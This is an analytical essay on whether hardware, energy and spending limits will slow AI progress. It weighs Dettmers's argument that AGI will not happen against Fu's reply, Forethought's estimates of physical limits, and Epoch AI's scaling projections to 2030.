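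### Capability over the same period

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into a single score. According to *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year.

AI capability sped up even as chip gains became harder to find and efficiency at a fixed number format rose by only about a quarter each year. Much of the acceleration came from a new way of training and using models, which no one could have predicted from chip datasheets.

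The index measures performance on tests, and high scores do not guarantee competence at a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its index.

The index also does not account for the resources behind each point. The recent gains came while training compute grew fivefold a year and data-centre power doubled. If power stopped growing and training runs stayed the same length, a 40% annual improvement in chip efficiency would let compute grow by only 40% a year. Developers of leading models have not faced that limit since 2020, so the record does not show how fast capability would improve under it.

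## Forecasts of general AI that turn on hardware limits

So far companies have kept computing power growing by buying more chips and more electricity. Anyone basing a forecast on hardware limits therefore has to estimate when that growth will end and whether general AI will arrive first.

Tim Dettmers, who made his name in quantization, expects gains from AI hardware to end very soon. He left quantization in August 2024, partly because he thought the field was reaching diminishing returns, as he recounts in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026). In December 2025 he extended that judgement to AI hardware as a whole in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (AGI means artificial general intelligence).

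### Why Dettmers expects scaling to end

Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical, so a processor has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they help much less with moving data. A processor's first-, second- and third-level caches use the same kind of memory, yet the larger ones are slower because their cells are further from the arithmetic units.

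He thinks engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but that it would be useless because memory could not supply data fast enough. NVIDIA's B200 can read 8 × 10¹² bytes and perform 9 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second, so it has to use each byte about 1,100 times to run at full speed. With the same memory, the faster chip would have to use each byte 1.25 million times.

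Dettmers also writes that data movement scales with the square of the distance. This overstates the growth in energy, which is proportional to a wire's length. The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, but designers put amplifiers along long wires to prevent this.

He then argues that linear progress requires exponentially growing resources. If every tenfold increase in computation improves a model by the same amount, three such improvements require a thousand times as much computation. He sees the same pattern in particle physics, where experiments cost billions and mostly rule theories out. In AI, better chips used to provide much of this exponential growth in computation, so costs rose only slowly.

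Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that manufacturers have since added one-time improvements, such as matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Companies can still improve how the chips in a rack work together, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, he argues, exponential growth in computation will require exponential growth in cost, so he sees "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" left.

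The datasheets support his point about one-off features, since number formats and matrix units account for a factor of 32 in the 255-fold efficiency gain from the P100 to the B200. They fit his date less well, since the P100 already had fast 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and the V100 had matrix units in 2017. From the V100 to the B200, operations per joule in the same 16-bit format still rose 5.4-fold, and Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar has improved about as fast as computation per watt.

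Dettmers offers no calculation for his claim that the transformer is close to physically optimal. He compares digital machines with the human brain, which he thinks could not be larger because a pregnant woman's body could not supply enough energy for two bigger brains. This limit does not apply to data centres. The largest one draws nearly a gigawatt, as much power as almost 50 million brains.

### A definition that includes physical work

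The claim in the essay's title depends partly on how Dettmers defines general AI, which he says must do everything people do, including physical work, at a sensible cost. He expects robots to have little impact because data from the physical world are expensive to collect, factories already have specialised machines, and chores such as folding laundry are worth little.

One reader, dirk bruere (2025), objected in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* that Dettmers had ignored analog approaches such as memristors, which are resistive devices like those in crossbars. He also suggested that robots could do valuable work caring for elderly people and people with dementia.

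If general AI is defined by cognitive work alone, most of the argument about robots becomes irrelevant. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise forecasts less progress in the physical parts of scientific research than in the digital parts. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what machines will do in 2030 but disagree about whether that counts as general AI.

Dettmers expects a great deal from AI in office work. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He added that an AI model had written over 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from thoughts he had dictated. He also reported that after spending more than 100 hours building a system to handle his email, he timed himself and found that he was faster without it.

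### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, answered with an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, as a vice president at Together AI, which runs AI models for customers.

According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu thinks today's systems are far from fully using existing chips. Leading training runs achieve only about 20% of the chips' rated speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%. He also calls models a lagging indicator, because those available in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had barely begun to contribute.

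DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the training figure. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run used 2.788 million GPU-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 17% of its FP8 rating.

Perfect use of the chips would make such a run about six times as fast. Moving from FP8 to FP4 could then double the speed, for a total gain of about twelvefold. At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, training compute increases twelvefold in about 1.5 years. Fu has therefore identified real room to speed up training, but developers can make these gains only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

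The low figure for inference partly supports Dettmers, because much of it comes from waiting for memory, which better kernels can't entirely eliminate.

However, software sometimes leaves hardware unused. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model with a mixture of FP4 and FP8 weights. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that this version did not work on AMD's MI355X on release day, so the testers had to run an FP8 version, even though the chip has FP4 circuits.

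The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) brought the two together in January. Dettmers again stressed memory movement, and Fu stressed unused capacity. They came closer to agreeing on how useful AI is and how widely people adopt it, which is what matters in practice. Fu thought that agents had become good enough even for writing GPU kernels, which he considered the hardest test, but he compared using them to managing interns. The two could both be right about current products, but they disagree about how much improvement is left.

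### Dettmers's dates so far

Dettmers predicted that scaling had one or two years left, the first of which ends in December 2026, and suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. Scaling has not stopped. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres have kept growing, and the best score on its capabilities index has kept rising.

The case for continued scaling in 2026 depends more on data centers and test scores than on published training runs. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. This doesn't show that growth has stopped, because developers often keep the size of their runs secret.

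The prediction about racks has not come true yet either. The growth rates in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* imply that the world's capacity to run agents per unit of arithmetic rose by about 77% in a year, which suggests that memory and the links between chips were still improving. Dettmers gave 2027 as the later date for both predictions, so a sharp slowdown next year would still prove him right.

### How far away the physical limits are

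Forethought's 2025 research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computation that would give the same result with today's software. If better software halves the computation needed for a task, effective compute doubles.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | Main assumptions |
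|---|---|---|
| Chips within the current paradigm | About 100-fold | An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 200-fold |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | About a millionfold | 10 bits erased per FLOP, and 10¹³ FLOP per joule today |
| Software | About 10¹²-fold | A person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ |
| More chips, powered from Earth | About 100,000-fold | AI takes 100 times its share of electricity, and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold |

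Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS, the current paradigm, can reach between 50 and 1,000 times the energy efficiency of the H100, a 2022 chip. The B200 is already 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

The millionfold estimate is too high for ordinary digital logic. Forethought multiplies the Landauer limit by 10 bits per FLOP, but a switch at that limit fails about half the time. If each operation took 10 switching events at 100 kT each, enough energy for reliable switching, a joule would power 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, 24,000 times today's figure. Even the most efficient 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues consider switches 30 transistors, which lowers the gain to about 8,000-fold. The remaining factor of roughly 100 would have to come from reversible computing.

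The software estimate is by far the largest and the least certain. Forethought compares the assumed training run for GPT-6 with human learning and finds a 100,000-fold gap in compute. The figure for human learning corresponds to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, would put the gap between a thousandfold and ten-million-fold. Grok 4's training run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if a model of that size were the right comparison, the gap would be 500-fold.

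Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude, based on judgement rather than measurement, because people learn from poor data and the brain did not evolve for efficient study. It presents the whole analysis as rough and warns that progress could slow long before reaching any physical limit.

Dettmers and Forethought thus disagree most about software, where physics gives little guidance. A reader of *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a forum post from about 2020, cited an OpenAI study in which training an image classifier became 44 times as efficient over seven years. That is a gain of 72% a year, faster than chips have improved, but it doesn't show how much more efficient software can become.

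The post itself illustrates how forecasts based on physical limits can fail. Its author calculated that a transistor switch in 2020 used 1,175 times the Landauer limit and expected this margin to last 10 to 20 years. After that, AI would need new algorithms, and its progress might stall. (The distance looks much larger when measured per operation, as in Forethought's estimate, because one operation takes many switches.)

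The post's author thought a computer at the Landauer limit would let developers scale up a thousandfold from GPT-3 and train a GPT-4 and perhaps a GPT-5. The author expected that going further would take new algorithms or an effort like the Manhattan Project. The post's figures imply that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much. Grok 4's developers reached that scale with ordinary chips, which use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, because they were willing to buy a great many of them.

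### Limits on training up to 2030

Spending and construction are therefore more likely than thermodynamics to limit AI over the next few years. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined power, chip production, training data and the delays within a training run. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest constraint, followed by chip production.

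Delays matter because each training step depends on the one before. If a step takes at least a second, a 100-day run can have at most 8.64 million steps, and the only way to use more chips is to process more data in each step. Spreading a step over more chips also makes them exchange more data, and beyond some point the chips spend much of their time waiting.

Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that data movement starts to hold back training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and that training hits a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger batches, meaning more data per training step, could raise both limits if the model still learns well from them.

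The table shows when training runs would reach these sizes, starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025. The last column assumes that only chip efficiency keeps improving, at 40% a year.

| Limit | Size of run | Date at fivefold growth a year | Date at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data movement | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Late 2027 | 2036 |
| Feasible by 2030, mainly because of power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Early 2029 | 2043 |
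| Latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | Early 2032 | 2057 |

Epoch AI's analysis is the best quantitative support for Dettmers's timing, because its first date coincides with the end of his two years and has the cause he emphasises. In Epoch AI's analysis, unlike his, the first limit makes larger runs less efficient but does not stop them, and developers may find ways around it. An analog chip would not remove this bottleneck, because faster arithmetic would not shorten the delays between chips.

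Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. If the present record of nearly a gigawatt keeps doubling every ten months, a single site will reach 4 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 16 in early 2030. In *Power demands of frontier AI training*, Epoch AI cautions that this much growth may not be feasible, especially at the upper end, because the forecast does not model bottlenecks in supplying power.

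An April 2025 paper by Epoch AI extended the trend for AI supercomputers to June 2030 and projected a machine with 2 million chips, a cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI considered the chips and money likely to be available but noted that no industrial site had ever needed so much power. Companies could split a training run between several sites. At the pace recorded since the paper appeared, a single site would reach 9 gigawatts about a year earlier than projected.

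### What happens if growth slows

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress. Giving a model 100 times as much computation to answer questions typically raises its test score from about 20% to 80%. Ord found that the score rises only half as steeply with the computation spent on reinforcement learning, so the same improvement takes 10,000 times (100²) as much.

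At fivefold growth a year, that would take 5.7 years. Progress was faster at first because reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, and developers could increase that share quickly. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. Ord's forecast starts in 2027, so the strong results of 2026 do not contradict it.

*Slowdown After 2028* gives the financial version of this argument. Unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, its developers will not be able to raise enough money to keep increasing training compute at the present pace. Natural text for training will run out around the same time. Repeating this decade's increase would then take until about 2050.

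Simple arithmetic gives a similar date. If spending levels off and only the chips improve, at 40% a year, compute would take 4.8 years to grow as much as it now does in one. Five years of growth at the current rate would therefore take 24 years, from 2029 to 2053.

A burst investment bubble might not delay compute growth by much. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 could have 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use when it was written, or perhaps a third of that if the bubble bursts. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would make up that threefold difference in about eight months.

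Forecasters who expect general AI by about 2030 often accept that spending can't keep growing at its current rate for much longer. They think the computation available by then will be enough, or that AI systems will take over AI research and improve the software without needing many more chips, which Forethought calls a software feedback loop. Forecasters with longer timelines think the growth will end before general AI arrives, and that each further step will then take years. *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* predicts that the methods behind the current pace of progress will stagnate within ten years. It argues that this makes general AI less likely and later, but not impossible.

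So both camps can hold the same view of hardware. They disagree about how much computation general AI needs and how far software can reduce that amount, and no one has measured either.

### How much time a hardware gain is worth

A gain is equivalent to log(gain) / log(yearly growth factor) years of growth, so the number of years depends on the growth rate used for comparison.

| Gain | Years at 40% a year | Years at fivefold growth a year |
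|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| 200-fold | 15.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 20.5 | 4.3 |

If chips can still become 200 times more efficient, they can keep improving at the present rate of 1.4-fold a year for about 16 years. Training compute has recently grown 5-fold a year, and a 200-fold gain would cover only 3.3 years of that growth, so efficiency alone could never have sustained it. The rest of the growth, about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4), came mainly from more chips and longer runs.

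If efficiency gains suddenly stopped but spending kept rising, growth in compute would therefore slow only a little. Compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a training run 100 times larger than today's would arrive in 3.6 years instead of 2.9. If spending stopped growing but efficiency kept improving, the same run would be almost 14 years away.

An analog breakthrough can be valued in the same way. If analog chips cut energy use a hundredfold, and companies could use all the saved energy for more computation, they would gain the equivalent of 2.9 years of compute growth. A company that waited three years for these chips would end up slightly behind one that kept scaling digital hardware and increased its compute 125-fold in that time.

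Digital chips would also keep improving until analog chips reached mass production. If that took five years, digital chips would be 5.4 times as efficient by then, and the analog advantage would shrink from 100-fold to 19-fold, or 1.8 years of recent growth in compute. If general AI needed less than 3,125 times today's compute, the analog breakthrough would not affect the date of its arrival, since digital machines would already have reached that level.

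Even these figures overstate the advantage of analog chips. Chips cost more than the electricity they use, so a hundredfold energy saving does not make computation a hundred times cheaper. Analog hardware is also better suited to running trained models than to training them. The energy saving measured so far is also far smaller. In its rough mode, IBM's analog chip used about 3.5 times less energy per operation than an H100, which would be worth 0.8 years.

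Analog hardware would matter much more if growth had already slowed. If spending levels off in 2030 and analog chips with a 19-fold advantage arrive a year later, digital chips improving at 40% a year would need almost nine years to catch up. Claim 4 would therefore change the date of general AI most if spending stopped growing before digital machines reached it.

### Impossible, late or expensive

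Claim 5 can mean that a hardware limit prevents general AI, delays it, or makes it too expensive to run widely. Each reading would need different evidence.

Hardware limits would rule out general AI only if it needed more computation than anyone could ever supply. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. A million H100s, drawing about 0.7 gigawatts, can perform that many FP16 operations per second, and the largest data centre already has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. This comparison leaves out training and memory, and nobody knows how to write the software. Still, it makes it very unlikely that energy limits rule out general AI.

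A delay is much more plausible. If training general AI takes 10³² FLOP and developers reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030, they will still need a 500-fold increase. That would take until late 2033 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, but until 2048 if growth slowed to 40% a year. If general AI takes only 10²⁹ FLOP, a slowdown after 2030 would not delay it. Since the amount needed is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, hardware limits justify forecasting a wide range of dates rather than a late one.

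The chips and electricity needed to run general AI could limit its use even after someone has built it. In January 2026 Dettmers wrote that even agents able to do everything could not do everything at once, because the supply of GPUs is finite. If a machine with a person's abilities needed 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power, the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 could run 1.5 million of them. A hundredfold cut in energy use, whether from analog or digital computing, would raise that to 150 million, if companies could afford the chips.

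Some forecasts include a price limit in their definition of general AI, for example by requiring machines to do most human work for less than $25 an hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $25 an hour pays for 250 kilowatts, or 12,500 times the brain's power, so electricity alone is unlikely to push machines over that limit, though the price of chips might. A forecaster who uses such a definition would not count a machine that can do the work but costs too much, and so would give a later date than someone who expects the same machines but sets no price limit.
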